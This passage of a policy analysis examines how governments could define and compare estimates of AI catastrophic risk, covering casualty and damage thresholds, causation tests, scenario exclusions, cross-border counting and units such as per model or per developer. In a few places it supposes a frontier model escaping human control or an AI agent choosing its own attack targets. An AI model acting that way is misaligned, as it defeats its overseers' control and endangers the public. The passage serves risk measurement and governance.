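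This problem is worse for a single country because catastrophes are rare. If they happen at a steady rate, a state needs about 3 ÷ r years without one before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below r a year. It would need about 300 years to show that its rate is below one a century, but only about three to show that it is below one a year.

But a low threshold can also fill an estimate with events that ministers don't have in mind when they discuss an AI catastrophe. At one death, a count might consist mainly of medical errors and vehicle accidents, and a fall in those would be weak evidence of a lower risk from engineered pandemics. Small events are also the ones that records miss. *Disaster records*, from the World Bank's disaster-risk facility, GFDRR, contrasts EM-DAT with DesInventar, a database with effectively no entry criteria, which includes almost every event, however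 small. A state that recorded AI incidents the way DesInventar records disasters would look more dangerous than a neighbour that followed EM-DAT's approach, even if the same incidents happened in both.

A high threshold isolates the events governments fear most, and large events are hard to hide or overlook. But the estimate then rests on judgement, because no AI system has caused an event with 10,000 deaths. If one forecaster puts the chance at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%, decades could pass without new evidence to settle the disagreement.

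### How to measure money

Laws and company policies usually set a threshold in money as well as in casualties, because a cyberattack could do enormous damage without killing anyone. A money threshold needs more definitions than a death threshold. The most useful precedent is the EU Solidarity Fund, which helps countries pay for emergency work after disasters. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2012/2002* (2020) defines a natural disaster as "major" if it causes direct damage of more than €3 billion in 2011 prices, or more than 0.6% of the country's gross national income.

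In 2025 the fixed sum was worth €3.96 billion, according to the European Commission's *2025 European Union Solidarity Fund Annual Report* (2026). The relative test, 0.6% of national income, applies to countries with a national income below about €660 billion. Spain's threshold was the fixed sum, while Cyprus's was €170 million under the relative test. Wildfires that did €253 million of damage therefore counted as a major disaster in Cyprus, but the same damage in Spain would have been only 6% of the required amount.

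Even a relative test depends on the area that officials choose. When cyclone Chido hit the French island of Mayotte in December 2024, the Commission accepted an estimate of €3.6 billion in damage. This was more than the island produces in a year but below the threshold for a major disaster in France as a whole, so the cyclone counted as a "regional" disaster.

The six disasters for which countries applied to the fund in 2025 can also be sorted by the thresholds in SB 53. None involved AI, so the comparison only shows how differently the death and money thresholds classify the same events.

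| Disaster | Deaths | Direct damage | More than 50 deaths? | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, Valencia, Spain | 232 | €18.08 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclone Chido, Mayotte | At least 39 | €3.6 billion | No | Yes |
| Wildfires, Spain | 8 | €4.32 billion | No | Yes |
| Cyclone Garance, Réunion | At least 5 | €849 million | No | Depends on the exchange rate |
| Floods, Romania | None listed | €574 million | No | No |
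| Wildfires, Cyprus | 2 | €253 million | No | No |

One disaster meets the threshold for deaths, while three or four meet the threshold for money. If AI events are similar, most of the "catastrophes" in a wealthy state's estimate could be expensive events with few deaths, and a reader who sees only the total would not know this.

Whether Cyclone Garance caused $1 billion in damage depends on the exchange rate. The damage came to about $883 million at $1.04 to the euro, roughly the rate when the storm struck in February 2025, and just over $1 billion at $1.18, a rate the euro reached that summer. States can avoid this ambiguity by fixing a conversion date in advance. The fund does this for expenditure in other currencies, which officials convert at the rate for the day the Commission adopts the decision to pay.

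Inflation changes the threshold more slowly. The fund began in 2002 with a threshold of €3 billion in 2002 prices, which had risen to about €3.5 billion by 2011, according to the European Commission's *The Future of the European Union Solidarity Fund* (2011). In 2014 legislators changed the price year to 2011 but kept the figure at €3 billion, which cut the threshold by about a seventh in real terms. SB 53 has no price year, so its $1 billion threshold will cover smaller and smaller events as prices rise. With inflation of 3% a year, it will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years.

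States also have to say what kind of loss they mean. SB 53 covers damage to or loss of property, which it defines as "tangible or intangible". Intangible property plausibly includes cryptocurrency. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If a frontier model carried out such a theft with no meaningful human oversight, the theft could meet the law's definition of a catastrophe even if nobody was hurt. But an attack that stopped a country's card payments for a week might cost tens of billions in lost business while damaging little property. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "economic damage", which more naturally includes lost business.

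The Solidarity Fund measures natural disasters by direct damage and public health emergencies by government spending on the emergency response. For health emergencies, the threshold is €1.5 billion in 2011 prices or 0.3% of national income. EM-DAT separately records total damage, insured damage and the cost of reconstruction, which is usually higher than the damage because it reflects current prices and includes protection against future disasters.

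Monetary damage figures depend on who estimates them and where the disaster happens. Spain estimated the damage from the Valencia floods at €20.28 billion, and the Commission accepted €18.08 billion, 11% less. EM-DAT tends to have economic losses only for large disasters in countries with insurance. A comparison based on money will therefore tend to make rich countries look more dangerous, because they have more to lose and their insurers record the losses.

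### The price of a person

A threshold that joins harm to people and financial damage with "or" implies an exchange rate between them. SB 53 treats $1 billion as equivalent to harm to 50 people, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework pairs hundreds of billions of dollars with harm to thousands of people, or around $100 million per person. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the same pair of figures from the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023.

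The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023. This figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, not what anyone would pay to save a named person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied price per person | Multiple of $13.2 million |
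|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, top accident grade | 30 deaths | 100 million yuan | About $0.5 million | 0.04 |
| RAISE Act as passed | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.8 |
| SB 53 | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million | 8 |

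SB 53 looks close to the official value if all 50 people die, but the 50 can include the seriously injured. If all of them were injured instead, the harm would come to roughly $70 million, far below $1 billion, because the department weights a serious injury at about a tenth of a death.

No legislator or company presents these prices as the value of a life, so it would be unfair to read them that way. In practice, they affect the mix of events that qualify. At a low price per person, as in China's rules, relatively little financial damage is enough to reach the threshold, so a larger share of qualifying events will be financial. At OpenAI's price, the money test adds only the most expensive events. California cut the number of people in SB 53 from 100 to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied price and so shifted the mix towards deaths and injuries.

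A threshold that can be met by either deaths or money also misses events that fall just short on both. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property is not a catastrophe under SB 53, although most people would consider it worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody, which does count. States could fix this by converting deaths and injuries to money, but they would then have to agree openly on a price. That would be difficult, partly because official values of a statistical life tend to rise with a country's income. Estimating deaths and money separately avoids the need to agree on a price.

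### Converting from one threshold to another

Suppose one state reports the risk of events with at least 50 deaths and another the risk of events with at least 1,000. To compare them, an analyst has to know how much rarer the larger events are. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the yearly frequency of events with at least x deaths is

F(x) = C × x^(−a)

where C depends on how common the events are overall and a on how fast they thin out. To move from a threshold x₁ to a higher threshold x₂, the analyst divides the frequency by (x₂ ÷ x₁)^a. From 50 to 1,000 deaths the ratio is 20. If a is 1, the frequency falls by a factor of 20, and if a is 0.5, it falls by a factor of only about 4.5. C cancels out, so the conversion doesn't require knowing how common the events are.

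Researchers have measured the exponent a for several kinds of violence. They usually publish the exponent for events of exactly a given size, which equals a + 1, so the table below subtracts one from their figures.

| Events | Range of the data | a | Frequency falls by, for a threshold 20 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | At least 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 | 4.9 |
| International terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | At least 1 death | 0.93 | 16 |
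| All terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | At least 10 deaths | 1.4 | 66 |
| Separate events within a war | Varies by war | About 1.5 | 89 |

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains that the figure for interstate wars, from Clauset and colleagues, is based on the 51 largest wars in the record. The figure does not apply below 7,061 deaths, so it can describe how the frequency changes between 10,000 and 200,000 deaths, but not between 50 and 1,000. The terrorism figures, from Clauset and Woodard, cover that lower range, but with only one attack at the top of it.

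The last row comes from *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), which compares whole wars with the individual events inside them. The value of a is about 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars and about 1.5 for the events within a typical war. The difference comes from how researchers group deaths of the same kind. For AI, a state that treats a campaign of cyberattacks as one event therefore needs a different conversion from a state that counts each attack.

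The choice of the exponent a can reverse a comparison. Suppose state A reports a 1% yearly risk of an event with at least 50 deaths, and state B reports a 0.1% yearly risk of one with at least 1,000. If a is 0.53, state A's yearly risk of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is about 0.2%, twice state B's. If a is 1, it is 0.05%, half of state B's. With the exponent for terrorism, it is 0.015%, less than a sixth of state B's. The two risks are equal when a is about 0.77, and nobody knows whether a for AI events is above or below that.

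Conversion works much better between thresholds that are close together. Doubling the threshold from 50 deaths to 100 divides the frequency by 1.4 with the exponent for wars and by 2.6 with the one for terrorism, a difference most governments could accept. Going from SB 53's 50 people to the Persuasion Tournament's 800 million divides it by about 6,600 with the war exponent and about 12 billion with the terrorism exponent, a range too wide for the conversion to be worth attempting.

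Even a good record can leave the shape of the curve uncertain. Clauset and Woodard tested three mathematical forms on the terrorism data, which covers more than 13,000 events, and could not rule out any of them. They then removed the 2001 attack and used each form to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years. The power law gave 30%, or 35% when they estimated its starting point from the data. The other two forms gave 19% and 11%, so the estimates for the largest attacks varied by a factor of three.

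In the same study, the number of deadly attacks a year rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed close to 8%. This suggests that a conversion between thresholds can remain usable even when the total number of events is changing fast, as it may with AI.

### Why AI events may not follow these curves

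AI catastrophes would include different kinds of events, such as cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. Each kind could follow a power law with its own exponent, and the sum of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. The kind with the lowest exponent may make up a small share of events that kill at least 50 people but nearly all of those that kill at least a million. Terrorism shows some of this pattern, since attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail (a larger share of very deadly events) than attacks with guns, knives or explosives.

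The curve may also have gaps. An engineered pathogen might kill a few dozen people if it spreads poorly and millions if it spreads well, with death tolls in between unlikely. Something similar could be true of an AI system that escapes control, if its developer either shuts it down within days or cannot shut it down at all. In such cases, raising the threshold from 1,000 deaths to 100,000 would hardly change the estimate.

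Clauset and colleagues found that wars become very large mainly because fighting escalates. Civil wars tend to calm down once they are very large, but wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation, which helps explain why the largest of them kill far more people. Whether a is closer to 0.5 or to 1.5 for AI events could likewise depend on whether people can still contain an incident after it has become serious.

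Clauset and Woodard also warn that their method assumes the process generating attacks stays the same over time, which they consider unlikely in the long run. For AI the assumption is already doubtful over a few years, because models and safeguards change with every release. Safeguards that stop amateurs but not well-funded groups can also lower the exponent a, because they prevent many small attacks but few large ones. A state could then halve its risk of an attack that kills at least 50 people without changing its risk of one that kills at least a million.

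### Arbitrary numbers and several thresholds

Kasirzadeh argues that AI companies have not justified their thresholds. She asks why the line should be at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions, and who has the authority to decide. She warns that without a rigorous justification, interested parties can manipulate the thresholds. For example, a company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its system falls into a lower risk class. She recommends that international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers justify the numbers and consider how often to review them.

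Other fields have not found a rigorous justification for their thresholds either. PreventionWeb calls EM-DAT's thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 affected people arbitrary and suggests that 11 and 99 would work as well. The Solidarity Fund's figures were negotiated. In 2002 the European Parliament voted for a threshold of €1 billion or 0.5% of GDP (*European Union Solidarity Fund*, 2002), but the regulation set it at €3 billion or 0.6% of national income.

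An arbitrary threshold does little harm to a comparison between countries as long as everyone uses the same one and fixes it before making the estimates. The more serious part of Kasirzadeh's criticism is that thresholds can be manipulated. In the invented table in the first section, country A's government would prefer a threshold of 10,000 deaths and country B's a threshold of ten, and both could cite respectable precedents.

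A state can avoid choosing a single threshold by reporting at several, a practice that Koessler and colleagues found to be common among regulators who limit deaths. For AI, it could report the yearly frequency of events with more than 50, 1,000, 10,000 and one million deaths. The first three match, in order, the American state laws, the top band of the British risk register and the top bands of the Dutch and Swiss registers, so officials could compare AI with other emergencies they already plan for. The fourth would cover severe pandemics.

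Readers can also use several figures, but not just one, to work out the exponent that a government has assumed, perhaps without noticing. Between 100 and 10,000 deaths, country A's frequency falls from 0.01 to 0.0005 a year, which gives an a of 0.65. Country B's falls from 0.005 to 0.002, which gives an a of 0.2. That is much lower than the exponent for interstate wars, so other governments could reasonably ask B's analysts why they expect AI events that kill hundreds of people to grow so often into ones that kill tens of thousands.

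The drawback is that the four numbers in the table can look equally reliable. Within a few years a state may be able to check its estimate for 50 deaths against incident reports, if the estimate is high enough that some events would be expected in that time. If it turns out to be ten times too low, readers should trust the rows for higher death tolls less. Accurate estimates at 50 deaths would be a weaker reason to trust those rows more, because forecasters who can predict cyberattacks on hospitals may not be able to predict pandemics. States should therefore mark which rows rest on records and which on expert judgement. For now, the row for a million deaths would rest on judgement in every state.

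## Deciding which events, models and places are counted

Two states that both set their threshold at 50 deaths can still disagree about whether an attack was an AI catastrophe. One might count every attack in which a model helped, while the other counts only attacks that would have failed without one. They might also treat accidents, military operations, smaller models and deaths abroad differently. These counting rules can change a national figure severalfold.

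### When a model counts as a cause

Suppose four people with some training in biology try to grow a dangerous bacterium. They fail for months, until they use a frontier model to find out what they are doing wrong. They release the bacterium in a railway station and 400 people die. Another 60 people, who were not infected, die because the hospitals are full.

Under the but-for test, which comes from law, a state counts an event only if the harm would not have occurred without the model. If the group would have found its mistake in a textbook a few weeks later, the state leaves the attack out. The result can also depend on whether the state asks about an attack or a catastrophe. If the group could have killed only 30 people on its own, there would still have been an attack without the model, but not a catastrophe.

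The test in California's SB 53 is instead whether the developer's activity with the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The definitions in AGORA's copy don't state how large a contribution has to be. On a natural reading, ending the group's months of failure is a material contribution even if the group would probably have succeeded eventually. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the amended New York law also use the words "materially contribute."

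A third option is to count only direct effects. Koessler and colleagues give the example of counting harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces. The 400 deaths in the attack would count under this rule. It is less clear whether the 60 hospital deaths would count, and Koessler and colleagues concede that the line between direct and indirect effects can be blurry.

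Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, combined two of these tests. It covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without the model. Anthropic almost certainly meant to include attacks like the one on the station, because the policy named misuse as one of its two main sources of catastrophic risk. Read literally, though, the wording could exclude that attack, since four people released the bacterium. Kasirzadeh objects that the wording also misses indirect causes, such as an arms race over AI that makes war more likely. But a state that counted every indirect cause would have to decide how much of any future war to blame on AI, and two states would rarely agree.

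The choice of test can change the reported risk more than threefold. Suppose a state expects 0.01 attacks a year in which a model gives this kind of help, and its analysts think 30% of the attacking groups would have failed without the help. The state would report a risk of about 1% a year if it counted material contributions and 0.3% if it used the but-for test.

The but-for test can also miss attacks when several countries develop models. If a foreign model would have given the four attackers the same answer, the model they used was not necessary and the foreign model played no part, so neither country would count the attack. States can avoid this by asking what would have happened without any frontier model. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger among companies, each of which might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

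Material contribution is probably the better test for a shared definition. After an attack, investigators may be able to recover the output the attackers got from a model, but they can only guess what the attackers would have done without the model. States would still need to agree on worked examples of what counts as "material".

A report must also state whether it gives total or marginal risk, and which safeguards it assumes. The but-for test moves an estimate towards marginal risk, because it excludes attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase given in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A danger that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control, has no pre-AI level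 to subtract. The report should also state whether it assumes users can remove the safeguards, because attackers might get an answer from a modified copy of a model that would otherwise refuse.

### Which models count

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. If the attackers had used a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the attack would count in an estimate based on the European limit but not in one based on the Californian limit.

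It can also be hard to tell where a model ends. Companies adapt frontier models, combine them with other software and sell the result to firms that adapt it again. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list what such a system depends on. Attackers can also combine several models that are each safe alone, and Kasirzadeh thinks company policies neglect this possibility. A simple rule would be to count an event if at least one frontier model, or an adapted version of one, materially contributed to it. This rule would still exclude an attack that combined only smaller models.

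### Which scenarios count

SB 53 counts only events in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or other crime without human supervision, or escapes control. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack that people direct closely while a model writes the code, and an accident in which a supervised model gives a power company bad advice.

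The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of a model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion changes little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. The public information must come from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot claim the exclusion because a competitor's model provides the same information.

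The invented figures below show how far these rules could lower a national estimate. Every event in the table kills more than 50 people.

| Type of event | Events per year | Counts under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack, expert help not publicly available | 0.003 | Yes |
| Biological or chemical attack, same information publicly available | 0.001 | No |
| Cyberattack by a model without human oversight | 0.001 | Yes |
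| Cyberattack that people direct, with a model's help | 0.002 | No |
| Escape from human control | 0.001 | Yes |
| Accident during supervised use | 0.001 | No |
| Lawful federal activity, including military use | 0.001 | No |
| All events | 0.010 | 0.005 count |

The state could report a risk of 1% a year or 0.5% a year from the same analysis. The exclusions make sense in a law about developers' duties, since a developer can do little about a textbook or a lawful military operation, but less sense in an estimate of how much danger a population faces.

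Military use is the hardest scenario to agree on. SB 53 exempts the lawful activity of only the US federal government, so an identical operation by a foreign army could count. If two rivals each exempted their own armed forces, both could report that all the military danger came from the other. Governments also have good reasons not to publish estimates about their own weapons. A state that excludes its own military use should say so next to the figure, and exclude foreign armies too if it wants a fair comparison.

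Other regulators have left out dangers they could not measure or had no power over. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage from its 1983 safety goals because it saw "no basis for measuring risk" there, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, leaves out spacecraft that fail in orbit and later fall to Earth uncontrolled, because its powers cover only deliberate reentries. Nuclear analysts can still estimate the risk of accidents without counting sabotage, but an AI estimate that left out deliberate attacks would omit most of the total in the table above.

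### Why the number of scenarios changes a limit

The FAA used to set three separate limits for a launch: one for falling debris, one for toxic release and one for blast waves that travel far from the explosion. Each was 30 in a million, measured as the expected number of public casualties. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards together.

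The FAA already allowed a launch to pose a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, or 90 in a million altogether, and the new limit is 100 in a million for all hazards combined. A reader who compared only the 30 with the 100 would wrongly conclude that the allowed risk had more than tripled.

The change still affected individual launches. A rocket with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and five in a million from each of the other hazards would have broken the old rules, although its total was 50 in a million. A rocket with 29 in a million from each hazard would have passed with a total of 87 in a million. Both rockets pass under the new rule.

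The FAA also rounds the result to one significant figure, so a launch at 149 in a million passes. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant". The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish the two. Although the Delta II rocket had a record of 227 launches, with nine failures, accepted methods put its chance of failure on one mission anywhere from under 2% to over 4%.

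The same confusion could arise with AI. If one state reports a risk of 0.3% a year for each of three scenarios (biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control) and another reports 1% for all three together, the first looks three times safer, but its total is about 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk limit should also be lower when it covers fewer scenarios. Analysts also have to remove overlaps before adding up the risks. If a model escapes its developer and then attacks a power grid, that single event could be counted under both loss of control and cyberattacks.

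### One event or a hundred

SB 53 requires the harm to arise from a single incident, but its list of definitions doesn't explain what a single incident is. Like the property losses in the earlier example of ten cyberattacks, deaths may reach the threshold only when added together. If criminals use a model to attack a hundred hospitals in one campaign and three people die at each, the 300 deaths count as a catastrophe only if the campaign is a single incident.

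Grouping can also lower the reported rate. If 60 people die at each hospital, the campaign counts as one catastrophe under the first rule and a hundred under the second. A state that expects 0.01 such campaigns a year would report an annual rate of 0.01 under the first rule and 1 under the second, although the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 1% under both.

The FAA's launch rules suggest a way to decide whether linked phases count as one event or separate events. The FAA treats a launch into orbit and the later reentry as separate events with separate limits, partly because a launch can fail before any reentry. It treats a suborbital flight as one event, because the vehicle is bound to come down and nothing intervenes between launch and reentry. One company, Sierra Nevada, wanted separate limits for suborbital flights too, arguing that each phase requires its own operational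 decisions, but the FAA kept the single limit.

A series of cyberattacks would count as one event unless somebody made a new decision between one attack and the next. If criminals give one instruction and the model works through a list of hospitals over a weekend, that is one event. If they study the results each week and choose another target, each attack is a separate event. Probably only human decisions should count. Otherwise, a single loss of control in which an AI agent chose its own targets for a month could be counted as hundreds of events.

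Several unconnected gangs might also exploit the same flaw in a model. Their attacks would be separate events under this rule, but they would tend to happen together, which matters when analysts add up risks.

### Whose deaths count

A company that assesses its own model can count harm anywhere in the world. Koessler and colleagues think AI companies may need to do this, because they offer their services globally and a cyberattack can hit almost any connected system. States have at least three options, and the choice can affect which of two countries looks more dangerous.

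A state can count harm to its own residents from models developed anywhere, harm anywhere from models developed in the state, or harm anywhere from models deployed there.

Suppose country A develops a model and exports it to country B, and people use it in both countries. The model causes an expected 0.01 catastrophes a year. Of these, 0.006 kill residents of A and 0.004 kill residents of B. For now, assume no event kills people in both countries and there are no other models.

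| Rule | A reports | B reports | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count harm to residents | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.010 | None |
| Both count models developed there | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | None |
| Both count models deployed there | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | Counts everything twice |
| A counts models developed there, B counts residents | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.014 | Counts harm in B twice |
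| A counts residents, B counts models developed there | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 | Omits harm in B |

In the last row, both governments correctly follow a reasonable rule, but their combined count leaves out 40% of the risk. If both countries follow the deployment rule, they count all of the risk twice. They could fix this by each counting only harm from use within its own borders, but that requires knowing where the user was, which attackers try to hide.

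The words "developed" and "deployed" also need definitions. The FAA's authority covers launches within the United States and launches that US citizens carry out elsewhere. If every state counted AI models the same way, a model that an American company trained in Norway would count toward both countries. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by letting outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. A company that lets anyone download its model has arguably deployed it in every country with an internet connection.

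The American state laws in California, New York and Illinois share a definition of catastrophic risk that doesn't specify where the victims have to be. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, but 51 deaths in Brazil could still meet its threshold.

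Harm to residents is the best basis for comparing danger. Under the development rule, country B would report no risk while its people faced 0.004 catastrophes a year. The drawback is that B has to assess a model it didn't build. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about malicious actors and society's weak points. B would therefore need A or the developer to tell it about the model's capabilities and use. A country that develops models should also publish a figure for the harm those models could do anywhere, because it has the most power to reduce that harm.

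Counting deaths by residence can still miscount events that cross borders. With a threshold of 50 deaths, an attack that kills 40 residents of country A and 40 of country B is a catastrophe in neither, although 80 people have died. If it kills 60 in each, both countries report it, and adding their figures counts it twice. States can solve the first problem by applying the threshold to deaths worldwide and counting any such event that kills at least one resident. But an engineered pandemic would then appear in nearly every country's figure, and adding those figures would count it almost 200 times. National rates calculated this way can therefore be compared but not added. Expected deaths can be added, as long as each victim counts as a resident of only one country.

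The US nuclear rules are a useful precedent for stating whose risk an estimate describes. In its 1983 safety goals, the NRC measured the risk of prompt death for an average person living within 1 mile of the plant's boundary, and the risk of fatal cancer for the population within 50 miles. If nobody lived within a mile, analysts were to use a ring one mile wide, starting at the nearest resident.

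In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety agreed with a staff group that cancer risk should be averaged over people within 10 miles of a plant rather than 50. It pointed out that the goal limited the risk to an individual, because it did not depend on how many people were affected. Widening the area usually lowers the average by including people who face less danger. Suppose 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant and face a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million, and another 900,000 live between 10 and 50 miles away and face a risk of one in a million. The average risk is 10 in a million within 10 miles but only 1.9 in a million within 50. The plant would look about five times safer on the wider measure, even though the expected number of deaths counted would rise from 1 to 1.9 a year.

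AI has no plant boundary, but a government can lower its risk figure in the same way. If nearly all the danger is to people in a few large cities, the average risk per resident nationwide will be lower than the risk in those cities. Whoever publishes an estimate should therefore define the population it covers, for example "everyone living in the country on 1 January, including those travelling abroad", and state whether it gives the risk to an average person or the chance of a catastrophe affecting any part of that population.

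## Choosing what the risk is counted per: model, developer, deployment or use

A government that has decided which events count as catastrophes still has to choose a unit of exposure. The same risk could be about 2% a year for a whole country, 0.1% a year for each of 20 models, or two in ten trillion for each chatbot session. A reader needs to know how many models and sessions there are to convert between these figures.

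### How older industries chose

Aviation regulators count failures per flight-hour, nuclear regulators count accidents per reactor-year, and space regulators count casualties per launch. Makers of safety electronics count failures per hour or per "demand", an occasion when the equipment has to act. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety limits, has examples from all four fields.

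Each unit fits the way the danger arises. Aircraft parts fail with time in use, so a limit per flight-hour applies equally to a plane that flies all day and one that flies twice a week. A reactor runs day and night for years, and its fuel needs cooling even after a shutdown, so the calendar year is a natural unit. A rocket endangers the public only for a few minutes each time it flies, so the risk is counted per launch.

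The electronics standard, IEC 61508, shows how the unit can depend on the pattern of use. It sets a limit per demand for equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, and a limit per hour for equipment that acts more often or continuously. At the strictest of the standard's four levels, the limits are one failure in 10,000 demands and one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For equipment with one demand a year, the limit per demand allows one failure in 10,000 years, and the hourly limit, at 8,760 hours a year, allows about 0.9. With 100 demands a year, the limit per demand would allow a failure every century, which is why the standard uses the hourly limit for equipment that acts more often.

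### What a unit leaves out

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour as one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years. They divide a billion hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, so the figure is correct only for an aircraft that flies continuously. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours.

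Neither number is the expected frequency of crashes worldwide. A fleet of 25,000 such aircraft flies 75 million hours a year, so a type of failure exactly at the limit would occur 0.075 times a year, or about once in 13 years. The limit applies to each type of failure separately. If every aircraft had 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, all exactly at the limit, the expected total across the fleet would be 7.5 failures a year. Real parts are often much safer than the limit requires, but the limit alone doesn't rule out that total.

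Nuclear limits also leave out the number of reactors. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the American target for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year and the French target is one in 100,000. The French target is ten times stricter for a single reactor, but 50 reactors that just met it would together have as many expected accidents as five that just met the American one.

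### How the unit changes which activity looks riskier

Coal mining is the standard example. Between 1950 and 1970, American mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee, according to earlier work by Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch cited in *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997). The two rates moved in opposite directions because miners had become more productive. If 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year with one death, and the same number later dig two million tons with 1.1 deaths, the rate per million tons falls from 1 to 0.55 while the rate per thousand miners rises from 1 to 1.1.

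Wilson and Crouch thought a nation needing a certain amount of coal would reasonably look at deaths per ton, and a labour leader at deaths per worker. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff retells the example in *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, and adds other units researchers have used, including deaths per hour of exposure, lost life expectancy and lost working days. Each unit carries a value judgement; lost life expectancy, for instance, gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Which energy technology looks most dangerous also depends on how the analyst defines risk.

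Readers of national risk estimates want to know how much danger a population faces, and some units show this much better than others. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that there is often no right or wrong way to present a risk, and that the public should help choose the measure. Their advice is reasonable for a dispute over a waste incinerator, but national estimates have a narrower purpose.

The problem in the coal example can also arise with AI. If the number of chatbot sessions grows tenfold while the expected number of catastrophes triples, the risk per session falls by 70%. People living in the country would be in three times as much danger, even though a company could present the lower risk per session as progress.

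### Per model

Estimating risk per model suits the decisions companies make. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could largely stem from a few choices, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release also needs to know the risk from that particular model.

Counting risk per model is difficult because it is not always clear what counts as a new model. A company might update a model every month without changing its name, or sell it in three sizes under three names. A rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024 could serve as a definition. It required a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) or six months' worth of improvements made after training. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy relies more on judgement, requiring a separate analysis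 when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed in public.

Without a common rule, a state can lower its risk figures per model by splitting models. If a model with a yearly risk of 1% becomes five versions, each with a fifth of the users, each version might have a risk of 0.2%. The state's figure per model would then be five times lower, though its total risk would be the same. Fischhoff illustrates the general problem with lead, which may seem worth worrying about in the environment as a whole but not when the lead solder in tuna cans is considered alone.

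When one argument covers a group of models, a flaw in it affects the risk estimate for every model in the group. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, as long as it can justify the grouping, which saves a lot of repetition. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument and found that the report did not adequately support it.

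A risk figure per model also needs to specify how long the model is in use. If a state has twenty models that each stay in use for six months, they amount to ten model-years, by analogy with reactor-years. The state should then expect about 0.1 catastrophes if the risk is 1% per model-year, and 0.2 if it is 1% per model. Companies replace AI models much faster than utilities replace reactors, so the choice between these units matters more for AI.

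### Per developer

Counting per developer removes most of the incentive to split models, because every version counts towards the same total. It also includes dangers that come from how a company works, such as poor security or careless testing.

Anthropic already reports roughly this way. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. In each report, it has to assess each threat after safeguards and then give an overall assessment. The overall assessment is unusual, as Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to judge each risk individually in their safety frameworks and often don't explain how to combine them.

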